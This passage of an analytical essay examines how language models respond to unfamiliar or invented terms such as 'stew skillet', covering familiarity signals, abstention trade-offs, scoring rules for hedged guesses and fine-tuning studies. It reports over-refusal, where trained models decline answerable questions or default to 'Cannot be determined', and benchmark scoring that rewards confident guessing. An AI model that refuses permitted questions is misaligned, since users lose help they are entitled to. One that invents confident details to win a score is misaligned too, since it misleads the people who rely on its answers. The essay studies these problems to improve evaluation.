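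The same measures separated famous names from real but obscure ones equally well, so they too detect whether a name is familiar, not whether it refers to something real. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a system that abstains on unfamiliar names will abstain more often on little-known real things.

### What about "stew skillet"?

All these experiments used names of particular people, places or works. "Stew skillet" is different because both words appear many times in a model's training data and only the combination is new. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether the features mark such a compound as unfamiliar.

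The closest examples are two that Ferrando and colleagues use to illustrate their "unknown" feature. It responded to "Turquoise Submarine" as the title of a Beatles song and to "20 Angry Men" as the title of a film. So a model can sometimes detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar words. But each title differs by one word from a very famous one, and the sentence identifies it as a song or a film. The model may be detecting an error in a known title, whereas "stew skillet" isn't an altered version of a known term.

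A test on ordinary compounds could show that models detect unfamiliar ones or that they miss them. Ferrando and colleagues read the features at the last token of a name, which in "stew skillet" would be all or part of "skillet". The model has learned a lot about skillets, which could suppress the default refusal as Karpathy's name did. But by then the model has also processed "stew", so it could detect that the pair is new. Regular naming patterns might make new terms harder to detect. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* points out that names of bacteria follow such a rigid format that a made-up species looks right at a glance.

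To test whether a model can tell that a term is unfamiliar, researchers could use the invented terms from Jung and Gonen and the "zoodough" compounds from *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*. They could compare new compounds with rare and common real ones that share the same head noun, so that the head noun couldn't explain any difference.

The experimenter should then ask each model what the compound would mean and when the thing it names first appeared. A general signal of unfamiliarity might stop the model from answering either question, although the name supports an answer to the first. The most useful signal would rise when the model was about to invent a date and stay low when it was working out a meaning from the compound's parts.

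### What abstaining costs

A model can recognise a name and still answer incorrectly. In Brzezinka's study, even the smallest model's internal activity separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly. Under strict grading, however, that model gave a fully correct answer for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest model did so for 19.

Yona and colleagues collected published AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones on realistic factual questions. Most fell between 0.70 and 0.85. One study reported an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task, and another found 0.68 to 0.72 for biographies written by GPT-4o-mini.

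To illustrate this, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with well-calibrated confidence scores that had an AUROC of 0.71. The simulated model then withheld every answer below a chosen confidence level. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant also withholding 52% of the right answers.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model would answer 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and abstain on the other 59. About one in eight of its answers would therefore be wrong. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

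The AUROCs are measurements, but the 52% comes from a simulation and depends on the shape that Yona and colleagues chose for the confidence scores. Their larger claim, that models may never separate truth from error well enough to avoid this loss, is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that probes (small programs trained to read a model's internal state) often fail to detect truth on new kinds of question, and that models make some errors with high internal confidence. This evidence shows that current methods fall short, but it doesn't rule out better ones.

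No one seems to have replied directly, but Yona and colleagues themselves discuss the obvious objection that models may already represent whether a statement is true, in which case researchers only need better probes. Yona and colleagues doubt that one such representation covers every obscure fact. Brzezinka's results don't settle the matter. A probe of the largest model separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes with an AUROC of 0.93, well above the usual range, but results varied so much between models that Brzezinka calls this one only suggestive.

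The 52% figure is probably too pessimistic for terms that don't exist. It concerns right and wrong answers to factual questions, and telling famous names from invented ones seems to be much easier. A model that used its familiarity signal could probably avoid many invented histories without losing many answers about well-known things. The answers it did lose would mostly be about rare real terms.

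### Covering everything without error

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove a related theoretical trade-off that, unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound, doesn't depend on calibration. In their setup, a learner sees random examples from an unknown infinite set of valid strings and has a list of candidate sets, one of which is correct. It should generate only valid strings, and it should be able to generate every valid string it has not yet seen. The second requirement is called breadth.

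A simple example with whole numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose one candidate set contains every whole number. For each possible limit, another set contains all the even numbers but only the odd numbers up to that limit. A learner that has seen odd numbers up to 57 can't tell whether 59 is valid. If it generates only even numbers, it never makes an error but may miss infinitely many valid odd numbers. Generating every odd number as well would cover them all but might include invalid ones. More examples may include higher odd numbers, but they can never prove that there is no limit.

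Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no learner in a broad class can meet both requirements for lists like this, where valid examples alone do not identify the right set. Most interesting lists are of this kind. The class of learners includes models that generate one token at a time, and later work extended the result beyond it.

The proof assumes that the learner sees only valid examples. If the learner also sees invalid strings marked as invalid, it can meet both requirements for any list whose candidates can be numbered one by one. In the example, a single odd number marked as invalid would show that there is a limit. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore take the theorem as a reason to give models feedback on bad answers, not as proof that hallucination is unavoidable.

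The theorem also doesn't show how often a model must be wrong, because it counts any string the learner could generate, however unlikely. One open problem that Kalavasis and colleagues list is how much breadth a model would have to lose to reach a given rate of hallucination. Yona and colleagues therefore overstate the theorem when they describe it as proving that a model can't reduce hallucination below a critical threshold without a drastic loss of variety.

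For unfamiliar terms, breadth includes sensible readings of new compounds, which this theorem, like Kalai and Vempala's, gives no reason to count as errors.

### Looking it up

A model with a search tool can check whether anybody uses a term. Yona and colleagues argue that it still needs to detect its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how much to trust the results. They cite studies in which AI agents searched far more than they needed to. But an unnecessary search does little harm compared with inventing the history of a disease.

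An empty result is strong evidence against a term only if a real term would probably have turned up:

odds(real | no results) = odds(real) × P(no results | real) / P(no results | invented)

Suppose a term is as likely to be real as invented, and 90% of searches for invented terms find nothing. If the term looks like standard medical English, perhaps only 2% of searches for real terms of that kind would find nothing, so an empty result lowers the probability that the term is real from 50% to about 2%. If it looks like a local saying that people seldom write down, perhaps 60% of searches for real sayings of that kind would find nothing, and an empty result lowers the probability only to 40%.

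A search can also miss something real because of its wording or language. Someone who remembers Prone's Irish proverb about the beetle only in rough English might find nothing, although the Irish original is real. A search for the exact phrase "levamisole dermatitis" could return no results while medical journals describe the same rash in other words. When a search finds nothing, the model should try parts of the phrase and likely translations before it suggests that the thing doesn't exist.

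Finding search results doesn't prove much by itself either. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts* had to check that some of its invented names didn't belong to real people. A search for "Wilson Brown" would almost certainly find someone with that name, but he might not be a basketball player. The four planted texts about bixonimania all came from one team, so they amounted to one source. "You can't lick a badger twice" now appears in plenty of articles, many of them written because Greg Jenner made it up. A model has to read what the pages say about a term and check whether they are independent.

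An empty search result for a newly coined term can be correct but irrelevant, as it would be for the cook with the stew skillet. But it matters a great deal if the model is about to call the term an established idiom. Some of Google's Overviews did this right beside a notice that the exact phrase had no results.

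## How an evaluation should score a hedged guess

Suppose a model explains "chocolate crocodile" as "a piece of chocolate in the shape of a crocodile". It does well by the standard of Coil and Shwartz, who asked people whether such explanations were acceptable. Jung and Gonen would count the same kind of sentence about one of their invented terms as a hallucination, because it describes the term as if it exists. If the model offered that reading as a guess from the term's parts, it would pass their test, but only because they would count the reply as an abstention.

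Coil and Shwartz are right that two familiar nouns can support a good reading, and that someone who asks for a meaning should get one. But their test gives no credit for admitting that a compound is new. Jung and Gonen are right that an unhedged definition, read outside an experiment, suggests that people already use the term, but their test gives a helpful guess the same mark as "I don't know".

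### Four ways to score one reply

Suppose a user finds "stew skillet" in an old recipe book and asks a model about it. The model replies that a stew skillet is a skillet for cooking stew, that it was common kitchen equipment, and that it first went on sale in 1887. Say the model has an 80% chance of being right about what the recipe's writer meant, 40% about the pan being common, and 5% about the year.

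The simplest scheme gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If the evaluator marks the reply as a whole, the reply is right at most 5% of the time, so the good guess about the meaning usually earns nothing. If the evaluator marks each claim, the reply earns 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 1.25 points on average. Including the year raises that average slightly, so leaving it out never helps.

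Most tests of language models mark answers simply as right or wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found this in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

A version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper *Nature* published in 2026, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 76.8% of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini, which declined most of the questions, got 20.8% wrong. But o4-mini looks better if only correct answers count, because it got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%.

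At the other extreme, an evaluator can give a point only for refusing. The reply about the stew skillet then earns nothing, as would a reply that gave only the meaning. This scoring is reasonable for a question about the year when the evaluator knows that the thing never existed. If the evaluator applies it to every question, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

Kalai and colleagues propose a scheme between these two. The question itself states a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For an answer with probability *p* of being right:

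expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model that wants points should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75 and 9 at *t* = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle one as 2.)

At *t* = 0.75, the guess about the meaning has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it is just worth making. The expected score is −1.4 for the claim that the pan was common and 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8 for the year, so the best reply gives only the meaning. At *t* = 0.9, even the guess about the meaning would lose a point on average.

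The question should state the scoring rule, because otherwise the prompt gives a model no information about the penalty for an error. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a test of this on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They declined more often when the threshold was higher, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

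The same experiment shows how scoring can discourage a useful fix. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When they counted only right answers and the questions mentioned no penalty, the fix lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, it raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

The threshold scheme still does not account for hedging. "It's a skillet for cooking stew" and "It's probably a skillet for cooking stew" earn the same points if the meaning is right and lose the same points if it is wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and in the 2026 version they say evaluations should be able to handle answers that begin "I would guess".

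A proper scoring rule does handle them, provided that the model gives a number. Such a rule gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating their real probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a model states probability *r* for a claim, its loss is (1 − *r*)² if the claim is true and *r*² if it is false. When the real chance is *p*, the expected loss is:

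*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model says, and the other is smallest when *r* = *p*, so exaggerating and understating both cost something. The table compares the schemes for the three claims about the stew skillet. Higher scores are better in the first three columns of results, and lower ones in the last two:

| Claim | Chance of being right | Right or wrong only | Refusal required | Threshold of 0.75 | Brier loss, stated as certain | Brier loss, stated with its real probability |
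|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it means | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| That it was common | 40% | 0.40 | 0 | −1.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| The year | 5% | 0.05 | 0 | −2.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The last column also shows a weakness of the Brier score, which measures whether a probability is calibrated and informative but not whether the claim was worth making. The year has the lowest loss of the three, although "there is a 5% chance that it was 1887" is no use to a reader. A model could get an excellent average loss by listing a hundred years at 1% each.

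Scoring a hedged guess works better when the evaluator chooses the claims. For example, the evaluator could give the model a mixed list of real and invented terms and ask how likely each one is to be in use. The model then can't improve its score by adding silly claims, and every question has a definite answer.

### When no fact settles the meaning

The 80% chance in the example depends on the recipe's writer having had a meaning in mind. But a program put together "entermolecule chemistry", so nobody meant anything by it, and the evaluator has nothing to compare a guess with.

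If someone coined the phrase, an evaluator could score the guess against what that person meant. This is the right standard when the user coined it and the conversation contains enough clues, because a cook who asks about a stew skillet wants help with that particular pan. But if a name makes sense only in the situation where it was coined, like "apple-juice seat", this standard can reward a lucky guess. Kalai and colleagues mention a similar problem, in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Their framework leaves such cases out because an evaluator can't tell from the prompt and reply alone that anything went wrong.

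The alternative is to ask many people what the phrase would mean and compare the model's answers with theirs. Suppose 60 out of 100 people take "whale knife" to mean a knife that whalers use, 30 a knife with a picture of a whale on it, and 10 something else. If the answer key contains only the whalers' knife, a model that gives each answer as often as people do will score 60%, while a model that always gives the whalers' knife will score 100%.

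A fairer score uses the whole distribution. If *q* is the share that the model gives to each reading and *f* is the share of people who gave it, the evaluator can add up the squared differences:

distance = (*q*₁ − *f*₁)² + (*q*₂ − *f*₂)² + (*q*₃ − *f*₃)²

A model that puts all its probability on the whalers' knife has a distance of 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.26. A model that gives the three options 70%, 20% and 10% has a distance of 0.02. Most users would not want the percentages, but they could use the answer "probably a knife for whalers, though it could be one with a whale on it".

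Listing more reference answers doesn't solve the problem if a program compares only the wording. Coil and Shwartz had an average of about 44 reference paraphrases for each of their 110 established test compounds. On METEOR, a standard measure of overlap in wording, the language model T5 scored 69.81 and GPT-3 scored 56.27. But human judges accepted nearly all of GPT-3's explanations and only 65.35% of T5's. T5 had learned the style of the references and explained "reflex action" as an "action performed to perform reflexes". GPT-3 called it a sudden, involuntary response to a stimulus, which is right but shares few words with the expected pattern.

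People therefore have to judge the meaning, and there should be more than a few of them. Coil and Shwartz used the majority verdict of three workers for these compounds. If 60% of people would accept a reading, a majority of three randomly chosen people will reject it about 35% of the time. This matters little for an average over many compounds, but it makes the score for any single compound unreliable.

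An evaluator should score established terms against their actual meanings and use people's readings as the standard only for newly coined terms. The parts of an established term can suggest the wrong meaning, as they do in "ringworm".

### Wording that matches the model's confidence

In conversation, people hedge with words like "probably" more often than with percentages, so an evaluator also needs a standard for wording. Yona and colleagues propose faithful uncertainty, which requires the confidence expressed in a reply to match the model's own confidence in that answer. It doesn't require the model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, a harder task that models do imperfectly.

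To measure the model's own confidence in a claim, the evaluator asks the same question *k* more times and counts the answers that contradict the claim:

confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers) / *k*

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Because the answers disagree, stating any of them without a hedge would be unfaithful to the model's uncertainty.

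The evaluator then estimates how decisive the wording is, meaning how likely a reader would think the claim was from the language alone. In practice, another language model usually makes this estimate. The faithfulness of a reply is:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in the reply

Suppose a model answers the stew skillet question ten more times. Nine answers agree with the original reply about the meaning and one agrees about the year 1887, so the confidences are 0.9 and 0.1. If the original reply states both claims flatly, with a decisiveness of 0.95 each, its faithfulness is 1 − (0.05 + 0.85)/2 = 0.55. If it says "probably" about the meaning (0.8) and "may have been" about the year (0.5), its faithfulness is 0.75. If it gives only the meaning, with the same "probably", its faithfulness is 0.9.

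To compare models, Yona and colleagues average faithfulness giving equal weight to every level of confidence, so a model that is usually sure doesn't score high just for sounding sure. They report that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence.

Faithful wording can still be wrong. A model that gives the same false date every time has a confidence of 1 by this measure, so it can state the date without hedging and still count as faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes that only more knowledge can fix. For an unfamiliar term, there may be no knowledge to add, and a consistent invention misleads a user as much as an inconsistent one. An evaluation should therefore score faithfulness in addition to checking the claims.

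### Objections to giving credit for hedges

If hedges earn credit, a model could hedge everything. Yona and colleagues answer that faithful wording has to vary with the model's confidence, but their average score doesn't fully enforce this. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5, while a model that worded every claim as 50% likely would score 0.75 by the same formula, because its wording would differ from its confidence by only 0.25 on average. That is higher than the range they report for the best models. An evaluator should therefore also check whether a model's firmly worded claims are right more often than its hedged ones, and should include terms the model certainly knows, so that an answer like "Photosynthesis may be something that plants do" loses points.

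A model can also hedge by being vague. Some workers who wrote the original reference paraphrases for Coil and Shwartz's established compounds submitted phrases such as "drawing of chalk", which only join the nouns with "of". The scoring system at the time rewarded such phrases, and a program that gave the same generic ones for every compound did moderately well. Coil and Shwartz removed paraphrases of this kind. A guess about a new compound should earn credit only if it says how the two nouns are related.

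Hedges are also useful only if readers notice them, and the evidence suggests that readers notice at least some. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an imaginary AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people agreed with the answers less often and got more questions right. They still relied too much on wrong answers, though less than they did without the hedge. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker and statistically insignificant effect.

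Other features of an answer can weaken the effect of a hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't improve its accuracy. People also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, but less so when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people rely heavily on a model's answers even when nothing in the wording expresses certainty. An evaluator should therefore treat a plain statement as a confident one.

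These experiments support giving more credit for a clear first-person hedge close to the claim than for a general warning at the end of a long answer. However, none of them used made-up terms, where the reader has even less to check a claim against. Scoring this way would also help with the complaint that constant hedging annoys users. Yona and colleagues suggest flagging only the doubtful part, such as a single date or a line of code.

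The judge can also be misled, since a cautious tone can make a bad answer look responsible and a fluent one can make it look correct. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* mentions evidence that language models used as judges sometimes accept long but wrong answers, even in mathematics. The evaluator can reduce this problem by having one judge decide whether the claims are right, with the hedges removed, and another estimate decisiveness from the wording alone. The evaluator can also test the first judge on pairs of replies that differ only in tone, which should get the same mark for content.

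The most serious objection is that a hedged invention can still mislead. A bare "may have" in front of an invented date does this, and even "this is a wild guess, but 1887" can do harm if somebody copies the year into an article without the hedge. Yet calling the date a wild guess is faithful if the model has almost no confidence in it.

Faithful uncertainty can't answer this objection alone, because it covers how to word a claim, not whether to make it. The threshold scheme addresses that second question by making silence a better choice than a guess with a 5% chance of being right. A model can also make a broader claim that it has grounds for, such as answering a question about a date with "Sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30", an example from Kalai and colleagues.

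### Should useful invention earn points?

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* that some hallucinations are valuable, and they built a benchmark, HIC-Bench, to separate "intelligent" hallucinations from "defective" ones. They gave six models 100 open-ended tasks from ten scientific fields, such as designing a new form of transport that uses quantum levitation. One answer they count as intelligent proposed that vehicles with superconducting plates would hover over roads with built-in levitation grids.

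Two language models rated each answer from 1 to 5. An answer counted as an intelligent hallucination if it scored at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. But Yang and colleagues don't require any part of the answer to be false, so a good new idea that contains no errors counts as a hallucination.

The "defective" category has a similar problem because it includes both false statements and answers that miss the question. For example, one reply to the transport task was about working with local governments on planning rules, which doesn't answer the question but isn't made up.

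Yang and colleagues combine the share of intelligent answers (I) and the share of defective ones (D) into a single score, normally with these weights:

score = 0.6 × I + 0.4 × (1 − D − I) = 0.4 + 0.2 × I − 0.4 × D

One defective answer therefore cancels out two intelligent ones. A model that gave only dull, correct answers would score 40%, more than GPT-4o mini scored with the standard prompt (38.58%).

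The benchmark provides some evidence that a model can offer more useful ideas without making more errors. When Yang and colleagues removed the prompt's requirements for feasibility and strict logic, GPT-4o's share of intelligent answers rose from 9.6% to 18.6% and its share of defective ones fell from 1.3% to 0.5%. The judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which were also among the models tested. Human reviewers checked 600 answers and agreed with 85.4% of the "intelligent" labels. They found only about 25 defective answers in that sample, too few to measure reliably how well the judges recognise errors.

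HIC-Bench is a poor model for scoring unfamiliar terms because it rewards originality. The best reading of "stew skillet" is the obvious one, and a reading such as "a skillet that stews its owner's enemies" would be more original but less helpful. HIC-Bench's tasks resemble requests for a term's meaning in one way, since both require the model to describe what something would be like, not whether it exists. Yang and colleagues warn users not to mistake intelligent hallucinations for facts, but their score doesn't measure whether an answer makes this mistake easy.

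### A proposed scoring sheet

The following scoring sheet is an untested proposal based on this analysis. It applies the threshold idea to each claim separately and adds a middle option for hedged claims.

The evaluator asks the model what each term means, whether it is established and when the thing it names first appeared. An open request to "tell me about" the term shows which claims the model makes without being asked for them. A grader then lists every claim in the reply, including implied ones. Giving a date for the thing's first appearance, for example, implies that it exists, while a reply such as "The words suggest a pan for cooking stew" does not.

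Existence claims, particular claims and the meanings of established terms all have right answers. They earn these points:

| | Stated flatly | Marked as a guess | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is right | +1 | +0.5 | 0 |
| The claim is wrong | −3 | −0.5 | 0 |

For a claim with probability *p* of being right, a flat statement has an expected score of 4*p* − 3 and a hedged one has an expected score of *p* − 0.5. A model therefore scores best by leaving a claim out when *p* is below 50%, hedging it between 50% and about 83%, and stating it flatly above that. At 80%, a hedged guess scores 0.3 on average and a flat one scores 0.2. Guessing a year that has a 5% chance of being right loses 0.45 points on average, even with a hedge. A model that hedges something it is sure of gets only half the available points.

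The evaluator can raise the penalty for unhedged errors where they are more dangerous. With a penalty of 9, which might suit drug names, an unhedged guess would be worthwhile only if it were more than about 94% likely to be right.

The meaning of a new coinage has no right answer, so its score is the share of people who accept the reading, from a group of at least 20. If 90% of them accept that a stew skillet would be for cooking stew, and the pan has no history, the sheet gives these results:

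| Reply | Meaning | Existence | Particular facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A stew skillet is a traditional pan for cooking stew, first sold in 1887." | 0.9 | −3 | −3 |
| "It may be a traditional pan for cooking stew, perhaps first sold in 1887." | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know the term, but the words suggest a skillet for cooking stew." | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that term." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

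The evaluator should report the three columns separately. In a single total, a model could offset an invented date by explaining a few easy compounds. Faithfulness should also have its own column, because measuring it requires repeated answers to the same question.

The test also needs real terms, or a model could do well by doubting everything. Each invented term should come with a rare real term and a common one that share its head noun. For example, an invented kind of dermatitis could go with "berloque dermatitis", a rare skin reaction to certain perfumes in sunlight, and the common "contact dermatitis". A model that flatly denies that berloque dermatitis exists loses 3 points, the same penalty as for inventing a disease.

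If a model declines to explain a real term, the evaluator should ask again and tell it to make its best guess. A correct answer the second time means the model could have given a useful answer the first time. The over-refusal rate is the share of real terms for which this happens. The evaluator should publish it alongside the other scores, with separate figures for rare and common terms.

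## What a model should be trained to say

A scoring sheet can show that a model invents dates, but the model will keep inventing them until developers train it differently. Language models are trained in two main stages. During pretraining, a model learns most of its factual knowledge from an enormous amount of text. During fine-tuning, developers train it on a much smaller set of questions with good answers, or reward it for replies that a grader approves of. Fine-tuning strongly affects how the model replies to a term it has never seen.

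### How a default reply forms

Suppose the fine-tuning set contains the question "Where is Benedict located?" and the answer "Hubbard County". If the model learned nothing about Benedict in pretraining, it can't work out the answer from the question. It can still do a little better on such questions by learning what their answers have in common, for example that they are place names stated without hedging. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model falls back on this kind of blind guess whenever a question is unfamiliar.

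They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model, using multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly across A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both resulting models did well on familiar questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second drifted towards B and C.

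In one experiment, three models were trained on general knowledge questions. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for questions chosen without regard to familiarity, and its refusals were unrelated to how familiar the test questions were.

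Rewards can also set a model's default response to unfamiliar questions. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a guess with probability *p* of being right earned 5*p* − 3 on average. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, guessing could never score lower than abstaining, and the model guessed. When "I don't know" scored 0, guessing scored higher on average only if *p* was above 60%, and the model abstained on unfamiliar questions.

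The comparison is convincing because only the answers or rewards changed, although Llama 2 dates from 2023 and a quiz answer is much simpler than an explanation of a term. It may also explain some invented histories. If the people who wrote the fine-tuning answers looked up each term and mentioned its origin, the model could have learned to include an origin when replying about an unfamiliar term.

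### New facts at the expense of old ones

Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can also damage its existing knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S each quiz question 170 times and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on an equal mix of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on test questions peaked at 43.0% before it had learned most of the unknown facts, then fell to 38.8% once it had memorised the whole training set. Accuracy fell similarly on types of question absent from the training set.

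In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught models the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million name-like inventions cut accuracy on facts the model already knew by 39 percentage points, while the random labels cut it by no more than 4. These results point to a different cause from the one Gekhman and colleagues had thought probable, which was that the model had learned a habit of giving answers it had no grounds for. Such a habit should have caused the damage with both kinds of name.

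The closer an invented name was to real cities in the model's internal representations, the more damage training on it caused. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece seems to make the model also associate names with similar representations, such as Milan, slightly more with Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding, that newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

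In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for moving its predictions away from those of an earlier copy of itself. This reduced the damage from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The result weakens the explanation by habit, but it doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, who studied replies to unfamiliar questions rather than the loss of known facts.

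The result matters for training models on made-up terms because the names in PhantomBench also recombine parts of real ones. If refusals spread the way false countries do, teaching a model to say "I don't know" about Bergadena could make it a little more likely to say so about Bergamo. Kaplan and colleagues did not train on refusals, so this is only a possibility.

### Adding refusals

The obvious remedy is to add refusals to the fine-tuning set. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first tested a model on every question in the set. They then added "I am sure" after the correct answer to each question the model had got right, and "I am unsure" after the correct answer to each one it had got wrong. In another version, they replaced the answers to the failed questions with an expression of uncertainty.

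The first version usually made the models better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones. On a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the largest model had an average precision of 68.9 out of a possible 100, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on unfamiliar subjects in another test, the middle-sized model scored 74.6, compared with 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

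A reply about an unfamiliar term may contain both a sensible guess at what "stew skillet" means and an invented year. Adding "I am unsure" at the end gives both the same warning. Replacing the whole reply with "I don't know" removes the invented year, but it also removes the sensible guess.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried the replacement method. Out of every 100 test questions, the ordinary model at its best got 43 right and 57 wrong. The model trained to say "I don't know" got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer about 41. Losing seven right answers to avoid 35 wrong ones seems worthwhile for most purposes.

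Later results make refusals look harder to control. Zhang and colleagues described refusal as a general skill that carries over to new tasks, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which it carried over poorly and in which further fine-tuning eroded it. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two Trust-Align models, which had learned to abstain when a set of documents did not contain the answer. The new test also accepted answers from the models' own knowledge. Compared with the models they were built from, accuracy on answerable questions was 22.7% rather than 49.1% for the smaller model and 24.5% rather than 57.9% for the larger one. On the questions they did answer, they were about as accurate as the models they were built from. So whether a model refused a question had little to do with whether it would have got it wrong.

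That test's rules differed from those Trust-Align was trained on, which partly explains its loss. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model trained with rewards to decline and then explain why, fell much less on the same test, from 49.1% to 44.9%. On PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works, it declined more of the unanswerable questions with almost no loss of accuracy on the answerable ones. This encouraging result is some of the closest evidence on rare real things. But *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that learned from refusal examples to choose "Cannot be determined" whenever a test offered it, even on science questions that all had answers.

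Training can drift towards refusal because a model can earn a reward just by abstaining, but must answer correctly to earn one for answering, according to *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026). The paper's remedy is to add harder questions that have answers. For unfamiliar terms, that would mean training on plenty of rare but real terms that the model can explain, alongside invented ones. The models in these refusal studies are all small, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest chatbots of late 2026.

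### Rewarding honest confidence

Refusal training sorts questions into two groups, but confidence comes in degrees. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give each answer with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and rewarded it as follows:

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier loss. Suppose a reading of "stew skillet" has an 80% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.8, it scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 when the reading is right and −0.64 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.64. If it states a confidence of 1, it scores 1 or −1, for an average of 0.60. An answer whose stated confidence equals its real probability *p* of being right scores *p*² on average, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its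 real chance.

Compared with a reward for correctness alone, this reward cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03 on questions about a set of documents, where the relevant documents were missing for some questions. Accuracy hardly changed (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the gap was still large at 0.21, though much smaller than the 0.46 with the reward for correctness alone.

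This reward gives a model no reason to leave out an invented year. A year with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns 0.0025 on average. "I don't know" with a confidence of 0 counts as a wrong answer and earns 0, so the model does slightly better by naming a year. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a result that helps explain this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. It implies that the reward used by Damani and colleagues is the threshold scheme of Kalai and colleagues averaged over all thresholds, with more weight on low ones. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making when the threshold is below 5%. If a developer gave no weight to thresholds below 50%, the guess would earn nothing.

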